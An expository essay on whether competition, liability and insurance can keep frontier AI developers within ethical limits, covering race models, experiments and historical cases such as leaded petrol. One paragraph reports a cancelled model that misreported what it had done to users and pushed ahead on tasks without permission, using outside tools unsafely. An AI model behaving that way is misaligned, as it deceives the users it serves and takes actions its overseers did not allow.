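# Markets, liability and ethical limits on AI development

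## What an ethical limit is and who pays when it is crossed

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence compete for customers, for capital to buy computing power, and for the technical lead. Some of their products can harm people who never bought them. Since long before AI, economists and business ethicists have argued about what keeps such a company from doing harm. Some hold that competition prevents companies from acting on scruples, others that customers, courts and insurers can make good behaviour profitable. In AI, the argument is mostly about frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose models and include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

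An ethical limit is a line a company will not cross even when crossing it is lawful and profitable. This definition is narrower than common usage. People tend to call an AI company ethical if it puts effort into safety, but much of that effort would make sense even to an owner with no scruples.

### Three kinds of restraint

An airline interested only in money has good reason to fix a chatbot that gives customers wrong information about fares. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that Moffatt could fly first and claim the reduction within 90 days. Another page of the website gave the opposite rule, and the airline refused the refund. In the small-claims ruling *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline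 to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in damages. Air Canada had argued that it could not be liable for what its chatbot told people, which the tribunal member called "a remarkable submission". The sum was small, but the same wrong answer can go out to every customer who asks, and each of them can sue or fly with another airline.

A company has less financial reason to take a precaution that mainly protects people who aren't its customers. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not release its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the general public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and attackers with such a tool could do severe damage. Anthropic instead gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft,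 and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software, so that they could repair the flaws first. It committed up to $100 million in usage credits. Many of the people this protected, such as patients of a hospital that attackers might have hit, pay Anthropic nothing. Anthropic also stood to earn money, however. Participants were to pay for the model once the credits ran out, and the company wrote from the start that it hoped to offer models of this class widely. It did so in June, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model, according to its announcement *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*.

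Microsoft refuses to build erotic chatbots, although the work is lawful and customers would pay for it. In October 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, announced that ChatGPT would soon produce erotic content for verified adults. He defended the decision by saying that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world". *After Microsoft invested $13 billion into OpenAI* (Rogelberg, 2025) reported that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, responded by calling the trend very dangerous and saying that this was "just not a service we're going to provide". Suleyman added that "other companies will build that", conceding that Microsoft's refusal would not keep the product off the market.

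Only a refusal of this sort is purely an ethical limit, and even that is open to doubt. The investor Mark Cuban warned Altman that parents would not trust the age checks and would move their children to rival chatbots. If Cuban was right, Microsoft gave up little by abstaining. Refusals of military work raise the same doubt. A limit is purely ethical if the company would keep it even knowing that crossing it would be profitable, but outsiders can seldom observe whether it would.

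A company's conduct alone does not show whether it has set an ethical limit. OpenAI had declared no moral objection to erotica, but by September 2026 it had postponed its "adult mode" several times and had no launch date for it, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). Neither company was offering the service, but only one had ruled it out, while OpenAI's project had run into difficulties. Later that month OpenAI cancelled the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Pearl (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, reports that the model was not always honest with users about what it had done and that it pushed ahead on tasks without permission, sometimes turning to outside tools when that might be unsafe. False reports to users hurt paying customers, who can leave, but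 reckless use of outside tools can also hurt strangers. The decision therefore combined commercial prudence with the protection of outsiders, and nobody outside the company can measure how much each contributed.

### External harm

The airline's chatbot and the hacking model differ in who bears the loss. External harm falls on people other than the company and its customers, so it does not enter the company's costs. Pollution is the textbook case. In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) describes AI in the same terms, saying that developers and their customers get most of the benefits of more capable systems, while most of the risk falls on third parties who have no choice in the matter.

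In a hypothetical example, a developer expects $50 million in profit from releasing a finished model now. There is a 2% chance that criminals will use the model to do $2 billion of damage to strangers, an expected harm of $40 million. Three more months of testing would cost the developer $10 million in lost profit and cut the chance to 0.5%, reducing the expected harm to $10 million.

| | Release now | Test first |
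|---|---|---|
| Developer's profit | $50 million | $40 million |
| Expected external harm | $40 million | $10 million |
| Profit minus external harm | $10 million | $30 million |

Testing costs $10 million and prevents $30 million of expected harm, so it is worth doing. But the developer's own accounts contain only the top row, where testing is a loss. If the people in the company go by those accounts, they will release now, even if none of them is wicked.

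If the same damage fell on customers who knew about it, they would pay $40 million less for the untested model and only $10 million less for the tested one, and the developer would test without prompting from a court. So it matters whether an AI failure is a customer accident, which hurts people who can take their business elsewhere, or a third-party accident, which hurts people who never dealt with the company. But customers can only respond to harm they know about. Korinek (2019), in *Integrating Ethical Values and Economic Value to Steer Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that the market will supply eggs from humanely kept hens if enough shoppers want them, but that prices can reflect only what consumers know, and companies can often hide unethical conduct from them.

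### Liability and insurance

Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused to others. It compensates the victim and adds the cost of the harm to the company's accounts, which would otherwise omit it. If the developer in the example had to pay for all the damage, it would test first, because it could expect to keep $30 million by doing so and $10 million by releasing now.

Lawyers distinguish two main liability rules. Under negligence, the injurer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the injurer pays for the harm it caused, however careful it was. Moffatt won under negligence. The Civil Resolution Tribunal found that Air Canada owed its customer a duty of care, that it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot's answer and lost money as a result.

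Either rule would get the imaginary developer to test, provided a court regarded testing as reasonable care and skipping it as negligent. The $10 million of expected harm that remains after the tests would fall on the developer under strict liability and on the strangers under negligence. Under negligence, a court must also decide what reasonable care is, which is hard for a technology that changes every few months.

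Insurance is a contract in which an insurer takes a regular payment, the premium, and promises to cover specified losses. It turns a small chance of a ruinous bill into a predictable cost for the company. An insurer that could see whether the developer had tested might charge a little over $10 million to cover the tested model and a little over $40 million to cover the untested one. The higher premium would penalize the developer for not testing, as a lawsuit would, but before anyone came to harm.

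An insurer that cannot tell developers that test their systems from those that don't has to charge both the same. Testing would then save a developer nothing, so it would have reason to stop. This is moral hazard, the drop in care that follows when someone else bears the loss. Korinek gives the example of workers, who cannot buy full insurance against unemployment because it would weaken their incentive to work hard. Whether insurance makes AI companies more or less careful therefore depends heavily on what insurers can inspect.

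All these devices depend on harm that somebody can prove and value in money. They can give a company reasons to be careful, but not to turn down a lawful product whose buyers are content and whose critics have lost nothing a court would recognise. Erotic chatbots are roughly in this position. A company that keeps the limit forgoes profit, and if crossing it harms anyone, those people have no legal claim.

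### Friedman and the rules of the game

The economist Milton Friedman made the best-known argument that a company's managers should not accept that forgone profit. Friedman (1970), in *A Friedman doctrine*, an essay for the New York Times Magazine, starts from the point that a corporate executive is an employee of the owners. The executive's job is to do what they want, which is generally to make as much money as possible while keeping to the basic rules of society, "both those embodied in law and those embodied in ethical custom". Friedman argues that an executive who spends more on cutting pollution than the law requires or the company's interest justifies is spending other people's money. In his view, the executive is in effect taxing shareholders, customers or workers and deciding alone how to use the proceeds, and taxing and spending are the business of elected governments.

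Friedman also doubted that such an executive would last. Shareholders may dismiss a manager who lowers the share price by acting on conscience, and customers and employees can leave for "less scrupulous" rivals. He argued that people in a competitive economy can do good only at their own expense.

Friedman's essay ends by saying that a business should increase its profits so long as it stays within "the rules of the game", by which he meant open and free competition without deception or fraud. Readers often overlook this condition and take the essay to mean that profit is a company's whole duty. Legislators and judges make the laws, and ethical custom grows out of what people in a society already expect of one another. A company's search for profit produces neither, so even this defence of profit takes its limits from outside the market. This creates a difficulty for AI that Friedman had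 no reason to consider, because legislators are still writing many of the rules and people have formed few settled customs around a product only a few years old.

Friedman also allows that owners may want something other than profit, as the founders of a hospital or school do, and that a sole proprietor may spend his own money on his conscience. A frontier developer whose owners truly prefer restraint can therefore practise it without violating his doctrine, as long as they are willing to pay for it. Friedman also observes that talk of social responsibility often disguises what a company would have done anyway out of self-interest. This did not much bother him, but it is a practical problem for anyone judging AI companies, because outsiders cannot tell from a press release whether a precaution raises or lowers a company's profits.

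### Where restraint could come from

An AI company can be restrained by the conscience of its founders, executives and staff, by customers and investors, by courts and insurers, or by regulation. Korinek suggests that human sympathy evolved for small groups, so people who would not pollute a neighbour's garden have fewer qualms about adding to global warming. Conscience may therefore be weakest where AI development most needs it. Customers and investors can favour careful companies over careless ones. Courts can make companies pay for harm after it happens, and insurers can charge for the risk beforehand. Officials can forbid an activity, cap it, tax it or issue permits for it, once there has been a political decision about how much the harm matters. The dispute over markets and liability is about how far customers, investors, courts and insurers can restrain companies where conscience and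 regulation are weak.

On one side of the debate, *AI companies are just companies*, a column on FT中文网, the Financial Times's Chinese site, argues that AI companies will seek the highest return the law allows, and that when profit conflicts with a company's principles, "profit will win every time". The column attributes this to the companies' need for capital. OpenAI had just raised $122 billion in a single round from investors who expect a high return and know that the industry will soon need more money. The column argues that investors will replace an executive they find too cautious, and that a company that puts safety first risks falling behind technically. It grants that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is sincere about avoiding AI's dangers, but treats his sincerity as irrelevant to the outcome. Ethics Unwrapped, a business-ethics site at the University of Texas, likewise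 observes that people at the frontier developers have publicly acknowledged the dangers while competition keeps pushing them to put capabilities ahead of safety.

On this view, replacing the people in charge would not help, because competition also selects among companies. Where people disagree about what is wrong, the business goes to whoever minds least. Korinek says cynical economists call this "comparative advantage in immorality", and warns of a race to the bottom, in which each company takes less care because its rivals do and all end up worse off. Suleyman's remark that other companies would build the erotic chatbots fits this pattern. Formal models of AI races follow the same logic.

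The Financial Times column ends, however, by calling for stronger liability, so that investors stand to lose money when AI does harm, and the opposing thesis is built on that idea. Weil, in an essay otherwise about the gaps in liability, argues that liability should be the centrepiece of AI governance. On this view, if the problem is that strangers bear the risk, the law can make developers pay for the harm, and the profit motive that led them to be careless will then give them a reason to take care.

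Customers may help enforce ethical limits before any court becomes involved. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, argues in Briefly's interview extract *Anthropic's Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI* that "No one says 'we want a less safe product'". Fortune's *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* reports that the company's emphasis on safety has helped it win large business customers. If safety sells, rivals have to match it, and competition becomes what Dario Amodei calls a "race to the top" in Time's *Inside Anthropic, the AI Company Betting That Safety Can Be a Winning Strategy*.

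On this account, if carelessness costs a developer more than care, the developer will look for the cheapest way to prevent the harm, and it knows its own model better than any regulator does. Nobody has to persuade an executive to be good, and no official has to know in advance which precaution is best.

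## The argument that competition leaves no room for ethical limits

The argument has four premises: restraint takes a company time or money, rivals that skip it gain an advantage, the harm from skipping it falls largely on other people, and the people in charge give in to the pressure despite their scruples. If all four are true, a company that keeps an ethical limit will eventually either drop it or lose its place in the market.

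### Early statements

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled an early version of the argument mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice*, a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI fails, the result is a disaster, which every team values at zero. The model includes "enmity", a measure of how much a team minds losing, which ranges from 0, where a team is equally happy whoever succeeds, to 1, where it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

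The model's Nash equilibrium is the state in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. Suppose that no team knows how skilled any team is, including itself. A team that reduces its safety is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster if it wins. The two effects balance when safety equals µ/(en), where n is the number of teams, e is the enmity, and µ is the highest skill a team can have, on the same scale as safety.

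If µ is 1, two teams that are bitter enemies (e = 1) each choose a safety level of one half, so the risk of disaster is 50%. With five such teams, safety drops to one fifth and the risk rises to 80%. But two teams with an enmity of only 0.5 both choose complete safety. So even in this model, whether a race ends in recklessness depends on how many teams there are and how badly each wants to beat the others.

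The risk is higher when teams know how skilled they are. For the two bitter enemies, it rises from 50% to 67%, whether each team learns only its own skill or both teams' skill. A team that knows it is weak has reason to gamble, and a leader with a rival close behind has reason to cut its safety margin.

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, applied the argument to companies. They described safety as a collective action problem in which many companies would prefer that everyone be careful, but each has reason to be less careful than it would like. The costs they listed for responsible development include testing, safety research, delayed releases and not building some lucrative systems, such as a kind of facial recognition that could undermine civil liberties.

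To study a worst case, the authors assumed that companies care only about profit. They did not believe this, and warned that treating companies this way can be self-fulfilling. They also identified five conditions that help companies cooperate: the companies trust each other, they all gain a lot if everyone cooperates, they lose little by cooperating while others cheat, they gain little by cheating, and they all lose a lot if everyone cheats.

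### A race between two companies

A game with invented numbers shows how the premises work together. Two companies compete for a prize worth 100, and each can be cautious or fast. A fast company beats a cautious one 80% of the time, and companies that make the same choice are equally likely to win. The risk of disaster is 5% if both are cautious, 12% if one is fast and 20% if both are. In a disaster, nobody gets the prize and each company loses 50.

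The table gives one company's expected payoff. If both companies are cautious, there is a 95% chance of avoiding disaster, and each company then wins the prize of 100 half the time, which is worth 47.5. Subtracting the 5% chance of losing 50 in a disaster leaves 45. If only one company is fast, the chance of avoiding disaster is 88%. The fast company then wins 80% of the time, so it expects 88% of 80 minus 12% of 50, or 64.4. Its cautious rival expects 88% of 20 minus 12% of 50, or 11.6.

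| | Rival is cautious | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Company is cautious | 45 | 11.6 |
| Company is fast | 64.4 | 30 |

Being fast has the higher payoff in both columns, so both companies race. Each ends up with 30 instead of 45, and the risk of disaster is four times as high. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does best by defecting, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither defected.

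The result depends on how much the companies would lose in a disaster. If its rival is cautious, a company that goes fast raises its expected winnings by 22.9 and the risk of disaster by 7 percentage points, so caution is better when the loss exceeds about 327 (22.9 divided by 0.07). If its rival goes fast, the threshold is 280. A company that stands to lose more than 327, over three times the prize, will therefore be cautious whatever its rival does. Between 280 and 327, each company prefers to do the opposite of the other, so one goes fast and the other is cautious.

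Concern for other people can also make a company cautious. Suppose the founders of one company care so much about strangers that they treat a disaster as a loss of 400. They will be cautious even against a fast rival, which cuts the risk of disaster from 20% to 12%. But for investors who count only money, this caution lowers the expected return from 30 to 11.6, and if there is no disaster, the less scrupulous company wins four times out of five.

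Companies make this choice repeatedly, however. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) contrasts games played only once with a model in which firms respond to each other over time. In a repeated game, each company can threaten to go fast permanently as soon as the other does. A company that goes fast first then gains 19.4 once and loses 15 in every later round. Ignoring the chance that a disaster ends the series, caution can last if the probability of another round is at least about 56%.

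The threat fails if the first victory decides the whole contest. It is also weaker if a company can race in secret, because its rivals will respond late. This is a realistic worry, since AI companies often have stronger models in-house than those they have released. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models this secrecy as a delay before rivals observe a new capability.

### What caution costs and what haste gains

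Restraint slows a lab down, but perhaps less than one would expect. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, simulates the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A lab that puts half of its computing power into research gets through this period in 18 months. If it halved that share, it would take 22.1 months. The delay is only about four months because the lab's computing power keeps growing, so it would have more available for the later work.

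Whether four months matter depends on what a lead is worth. Askell and colleagues list several reasons a lead might last. The leader can keep its methods secret, its customers may find it costly to switch, and it can secure scarce chips, data and researchers before others do. But latecomers also have advantages, because they can build on the leader's research and know more about the market and the regulations. Askell and colleagues acknowledge evidence that these advantages often outweigh those of going first, and say that a race to the bottom is less likely without a first-mover advantage.

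The same disagreement exists about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of cognitive work at or above the human level. A report by the research organisation RAND describes two views. The first is that rivals invest and imitate, so an early lead erodes sooner or later. The second is that AGI differs from earlier technologies in ways that could make the lead permanent. The race argument depends on something close to the second view, or at least on a lead that lasts long enough to justify the risks taken to get it.

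How much rivals gain also depends on the kind of limit. Three more months of testing delay everything a company sells. Microsoft gives up the revenue from erotic chatbots by refusing to build them, but taking that business doesn't bring a rival any closer to a better general-purpose model. Competition therefore puts less pressure on a company that turns down a side product than on one that slows its main product, unless the side product would have brought in the money or data for the next model.

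In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) model when a firm gains from releasing an AI product early. Two firms each have a new product that may be unsafe. They can release it now, or test it privately and release it in a second period. If a firm releases first and its product proves safe, it keeps more than half of the market when the rival arrives. In the model, if one product is safe, the other is more likely to be safe too, because AI companies use similar methods.

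Suppose first that the private tests are perfectly reliable, so an early release teaches the firms nothing they could not learn by testing. Suppose also that a safe product earns $100 million per period across the whole market, that each product has a 20% chance of being unsafe, and that an unsafe one costs $450 million in liability. On average, an early release then earns $80 million and costs $90 million, a loss of $10 million, so the firms would jointly do best to wait.

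But the firm that goes first also gains an edge in the second period if both products are safe. With a moderate correlation between them (0.5 in the model), the probability that both are safe is 72%. The size of the edge depends on how much of the market the first mover can keep.

| First mover's later share of the market | Value of the edge | What the firms do |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | $14.4 million | Both release early |
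| 60% | $7.2 million | Both release early or both wait |
| 55% | $3.6 million | Both wait |

At 70%, the edge is worth more than the $10 million loss, so each firm releases early whatever the other does. At 60%, a firm will wait if it expects its rival to wait. If it expects the rival to release, it will release too, because the two would share the market and the loss, and the $7.2 million edge outweighs a $5 million loss. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by fear of missing out. Assuring each firm that the other will wait would prevent this race, but not the one at 70%.

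The more alike the products are, the stronger the incentive to race. If one product is safe, the other probably is too, so the firms are more likely to compete again in the second period, when the advantage matters. This kind of race is therefore more likely in an industry whose companies all train similar models on similar data.

Choi and colleagues also describe the opposite error, in which competition makes companies too slow to release products. When private tests are unreliable and the products are much alike, a firm can best learn whether its own product is safe by watching what happens to its rival's, so each would rather let the other go first. Sometimes only one of them releases, or neither does, although their combined earnings would be higher if both did. The result depends on a firm being able to withdraw an unsafe product before it does further damage. That is plausible for a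 chatbot on a company's own servers, but much less so for a model that anyone can download and copy.

### More competitors

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that more rivals make the race to AGI more dangerous. In their model, each firm divides its resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of a catastrophe. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, more of the total goes into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and with a higher risk of catastrophe.

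The model also has a critical market size, below which firms can expect to gain from AGI on balance. Above it, the race is so dangerous that the firms themselves can expect to lose on balance, yet they keep racing. As Dziuda explains in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the authors work, a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

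The two-company game can produce the same result. If the loss from a disaster is raised to 250, two cautious companies would expect to gain 35 each, and two fast ones would expect to lose 10 each. Each company still does better by going fast, whatever its rival does. Against a fast rival, it expects to lose 10 by going fast and 12.4 by being cautious. Against a cautious rival, it expects to gain 40.4 by going fast and 35 by being cautious. So both still race, and each would have been better off if there had been no prize.

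This argument could explain why the heads of AI companies warn of catastrophe while spending billions on the technology, without assuming that they are lying about the danger. If it is right, they also have a selfish reason to ask for rules that bind everyone.

In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it raises the risk only when the number of firms exceeds the critical size. When there are fewer firms, they may put some of the extra resources into safety, and the risk falls. Restricting computing power could therefore increase the risk in an industry with only a few developers.

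Other models differ on whether adding competitors increases the danger. Armstrong and colleagues found that extra teams increase it in most cases, but not where teams know only their own skill and skill matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take risks, and the more teams there are, the less likely a weak one is to win. In an earlier model by Polborn (2025), who also co-wrote the AGI paper, the danger arises once there are at least two competitors, and additional competitors then make everyone less reckless. So economic theory doesn't support a general rule that more competition means less caution. In all these models, though, having a rival at all can make a company take risks it would not take alone.

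Polborn also finds that all players choose the same level of activity in equilibrium, even if they value the prize differently. Only the most reckless player determines which levels are possible, so a careful company cannot lower the level by setting an example.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful, arguing that if one firm can convincingly commit to going slower, its rivals should slow down too, and all of them may be better off. Gan finds that rivals slow only part of the way, and that their response depends on how the prize is divided. In Gan's model, a single lab that holds back reduces the danger far less than a rule binding every lab would. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but does not restrict the pace of development. Gan concludes that the accord will not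 slow the race, because each lab still has as much to gain from speed.

### Who bears the harm

In most of these models a disaster also hurts the racers, which gives them some reason for caution. That assumption fits a catastrophe that nobody escapes, but not a crime in which someone uses a model to attack a hospital, since the developer may lose almost nothing. If the loss in the two-company game is zero, the companies have no selfish reason to hold back. When the rival is cautious, going fast is worth 70.4 and caution is worth 47.5. When the rival is fast, the values are 40 and 17.6.

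With many older products, what keeps customers safe also keeps strangers safe. Askell and colleagues mention Volkswagen's 2018 recall of more than 8,000 vehicles over a possible brake fault, which could have injured pedestrians and other drivers as well as the people in the cars. Buyers want good brakes to protect themselves, and those brakes also protect pedestrians. A model's skill at finding software flaws does not work this way, because it makes the model more useful to criminals as well as to paying customers.

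Even when a catastrophe would hurt the racing labs too, each lab counts only part of the danger it creates. Gan tries to separate this effect from that of the contest for the prize. In the simulation, three racing labs reach the end of the dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. A common rule that served the labs' joint interest would stretch the period to 69 months and cut the probability to 4.1%. Removing the contest before the other cause closes more than 90% of that gap. The contest accounts for 65% of the gap when the results are averaged over both orders of removal, or 44% in a version where racing carries a 25% risk. On these estimates, the contest adds about as much risk as the fact that others share the losses, or more.

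The 18 months and the 75%, however, come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that the labs would choose to race at that speed. The simulation therefore shows how strong the rivalry would have to be to produce such a race, but it is not evidence that real labs are racing that hard.

If the problem is that companies do not bear the harm, the obvious remedy is to make them pay for it. Choi and colleagues calculate how much they should pay, beginning with a single firm that has no rivals. The firm's interest matches society's when L = D/(1 + C), where L is the firm's liability, D is the harm to society, and C is the benefit to consumers as a multiple of the firm's profit. Suppose a safe product would bring consumers $300 million for every $100 million of profit. The firm then receives a quarter of the total benefit, so it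 makes the right choice if it bears a quarter of the harm, which is $500 million if the harm is $2 billion. If it had to pay the full $2 billion, it would hold back some products that were worth their risk.

This supports the view that liability can restrain companies, but only up to a point. With two firms, the formula aligns their joint interest with society's, but each firm still wants the advantage of moving first, which hurts the other. They can therefore race to release a product that both would rather hold back. Choi and colleagues recommend reducing first-mover advantages and making AI systems less alike. They think direct regulation may be needed where fear of missing out drives the race.

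### Whether scruples hold out

Experimenters have tested the claim that scruples give way under competition. In the best-known experiment, published in 2013, the economists Armin Falk and Nora Szech offered people money to let a mouse die. About 46% of those who decided alone took €10. Others took part in a market, where sellers bargained with buyers over a price and a completed sale killed the mouse. With nine sellers and seven buyers, 76% of sellers let the mouse die for €10 or less, according to Common Cause Foundation's *The Mouse Paradigm*.

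Falk and Szech suggested several reasons for the difference, including the excuse that "If I don't buy or sell now, someone else will", in the words of the University of Bonn's press release, *Researchers present causal evidence on how markets affect moral values* (2013). For goods without moral significance, the market had little effect, presumably because nobody needed an excuse. Microsoft could have used the same excuse to build erotic chatbots, as Suleyman acknowledged, but it refused to build them.

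The comparison is weakened by the fact that people who decided alone did so once, while the traders had repeated chances to make a deal. A trader who turns down nine offers and accepts the tenth counts as having given in. Repetition may therefore explain part of the gap, and a company would face repeated temptation with or without a market. It is also unclear how far one experiment about mice applies to competition in general.

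Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, addressed that question on a much larger scale. They invited research teams to design experiments on whether competition affects moral behaviour, received 95 designs, and picked 45 at random. They then randomly assigned 18,123 people to the 45 experiments and pooled the results. Competition made people behave worse, but by less than a tenth of a standard deviation, which is a very small effect. The gap in the mouse experiment is roughly 0.6 or 0.7 standard deviations.

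The effect also varied a good deal between experimental designs, by more than chance would explain, so any single experiment, including the one with the mice, is a poor guide to the general question. None of the participants was running a company with billions of dollars at stake, so the evidence is about ordinary people. It suggests that competition doesn't reliably corrupt them, although some forms of it may.

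Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested a situation closer to an AI developer's. They had 338 people play a race in pairs. In each round, a player could develop safely and advance one step, or unsafely and advance one and a half steps for a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe moves increased the chance that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A race lasted at least five rounds, and after that had a 20% chance of ending each round.

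The data did not support the hypotheses the researchers had registered in advance. Players whose risk could reach 90% behaved no more safely than those whose risk could reach 60%, and players' general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. In an unplanned analysis, Fernández Domingos and Han found that the best predictor of an unsafe move was an unsafe move by the opponent in the previous round. Players who had fallen behind also took more risks than those who were ahead, but this result was less robust and was not statistically significant in one version of the analysis.

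This fits the idea that carelessness spreads from one competitor to the next. It is weaker evidence about conscience, because the setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so nobody had to decide whether to endanger someone else.

Together, the experiments give weak support to the claim that competition makes people less scrupulous. But the argument does not depend on that claim. Even a chief executive who keeps their scruples may be replaced by the board or lose customers to a less scrupulous company. Laboratory studies of individuals do not test this kind of selection, which depends more on investors' patience and the size of a rival's advantage than on anyone's character.

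### Ord's objection

In the unpublished article *AI races*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that companies are unlikely to race all the way to the bottom on safety. A lab that cuts safety work to get ahead may end up with a disaster or lose to the other lab anyway. In Ord's model, which makes few assumptions, very low safety is an unlikely equilibrium because everyone has better options. The labs could draw lots to decide which one drops out, or enforce an agreement on part of the work, such as publishing their safety research.

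Much of this is right. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the value of winning shrinks as safety falls, since a team that wins with a safety level of 0.1 has only a 10% chance of a working AI. Cutting safety further is then hardly worth it unless there are many rivals. In the two-company game, drawing lots to decide who stays in the race is also better for both companies than racing if the one that stays is cautious. With a 5% risk of disaster, each company's expected payoff before the draw would be 45, compared with 30 if they race.

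A 2023 essay in Time made a related objection, pointing out that advanced AI itself might win an AI race, so rushing could be the losing move. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, works out when rushing is the losing move. It assumes that nothing changes if neither side builds the most powerful kind of AI, and that a side that builds it alone either wins or loses control of it. If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, building alone is a bad bet once the chance of losing control exceeds 10%.

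Above that threshold, game theorists call the situation a stag hunt. Each side prefers to hold back if it can trust the other to do the same, and races only if it cannot. An agreement can then last without punishment for violations, but each side must be able to verify that the other is keeping it. The essay notes that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk of disaster at 10% or more, so by their own estimates such an agreement may be possible.

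*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) replies that a disaster that strikes everyone counts equally against waiting and going ahead, so its size doesn't affect the decision. This holds only if a player's own choice doesn't change the risk. Suppose a company in the two-company game believes that its fast rival makes the risk of disaster 20% whatever it does itself. Going fast then beats caution by 24, whether the company would lose 50 or 50 million in a disaster. In the original game, the company's own caution lowers the risk from 20% to 12%, so a large enough loss makes caution the better choice.

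The disagreement is therefore largely about whether a company thinks its own restraint makes a difference. A company with one equal competitor can reasonably think it does, but one with nine competitors, or one that believes a reckless rival is about to finish first, has less reason to.

Ord's objection also does not rule out a lesser failure, in which competition weakens safety without eliminating it. The two companies that race in the game still avoid disaster four times out of five, but their risk is four times what it would have been if they had cooperated. They do not cut safety further because a disaster would hurt them too. But this danger to themselves does not protect people harmed by a product that works exactly as its maker intended and does the company no damage.

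## Leaded petrol, the Ford Pinto and the Boeing 737 MAX

Leaded petrol satisfied motorists while its exhaust spread a poison through the air of almost every city. The Ford Pinto, a small car of the 1970s, and the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner, were more familiar failures, in which a defective product killed the people using it. In all three cases, someone inside the company had warning of the danger before most of the harm occurred, and acting on it would have taken money or time. The cases differ in what customers, courts and insurers could do.

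### Leaded petrol

In December 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, discovered that a small dose of tetraethyl lead stops "knock", the uneven burning of fuel that wastes an engine's power. Ethanol also prevents knock, but anybody could distil it, whereas General Motors could patent the use of lead. In 1924 General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey founded the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation to sell the additive.

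Physicians had known for centuries that lead was poisonous, and Midgley spent part of early 1923 recovering from lead poisoning. In October 1924 five workers died at Standard Oil's Bayway plant in New Jersey, some of them after violent hallucinations, and dozens more fell ill. The additive killed more than a dozen workers at Bayway and two other plants in about two years. New York City and several other authorities banned leaded petrol, and in May 1925 Ethyl suspended sales.

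That month the US Surgeon General called a conference, where Alice Hamilton of Harvard and Yandell Henderson of Yale argued that leaded petrol endangered the public as well as factory workers, because exhaust would slowly expose everyone. A committee of experts then had about seven months to investigate. It compared drivers and garage workers who used leaded petrol with others who did not, and reported in January 1926 that it saw no good grounds for a ban. It also warned that harm might take longer to appear, and asked the government to continue the research. The government left that work to the industry, and Ethyl resumed sales.

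For the next four decades, the leading authority on lead in the human body was Robert Kehoe, Ethyl's medical adviser, whose laboratory at the University of Cincinnati was funded largely by Ethyl, General Motors and the chemical company DuPont. Kehoe found lead in everyone he tested, including Mexican villagers who lived far from traffic, and concluded that it was a natural part of the body. He held that people excrete the lead they take in and that it does no harm below a fairly high threshold. But the villagers were a poor comparison because they ate from lead-glazed pottery. Kehoe also maintained that critics had to prove harm before anyone restricted the product, and few people outside the industry had the money to look for evidence.

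The challenge came from Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology with no background in public health. Patterson was measuring lead in rocks and meteorites to work out the age of the Earth, but found that lead from the surroundings contaminated every sample. He built one of the first ultra-clean laboratories to keep it out. In *Contaminated and Natural Lead Environments of Man* (1965), Patterson estimated that Americans carried about a hundred times as much lead as they naturally would. Kehoe had mistaken typical lead levels for natural ones. Measurements of Greenland ice later confirmed that lead in the air had risen steeply since about 1940. Patterson lost research funding from the oil industry, and in 1971 the National Research Council left him off its panel on lead in the air.

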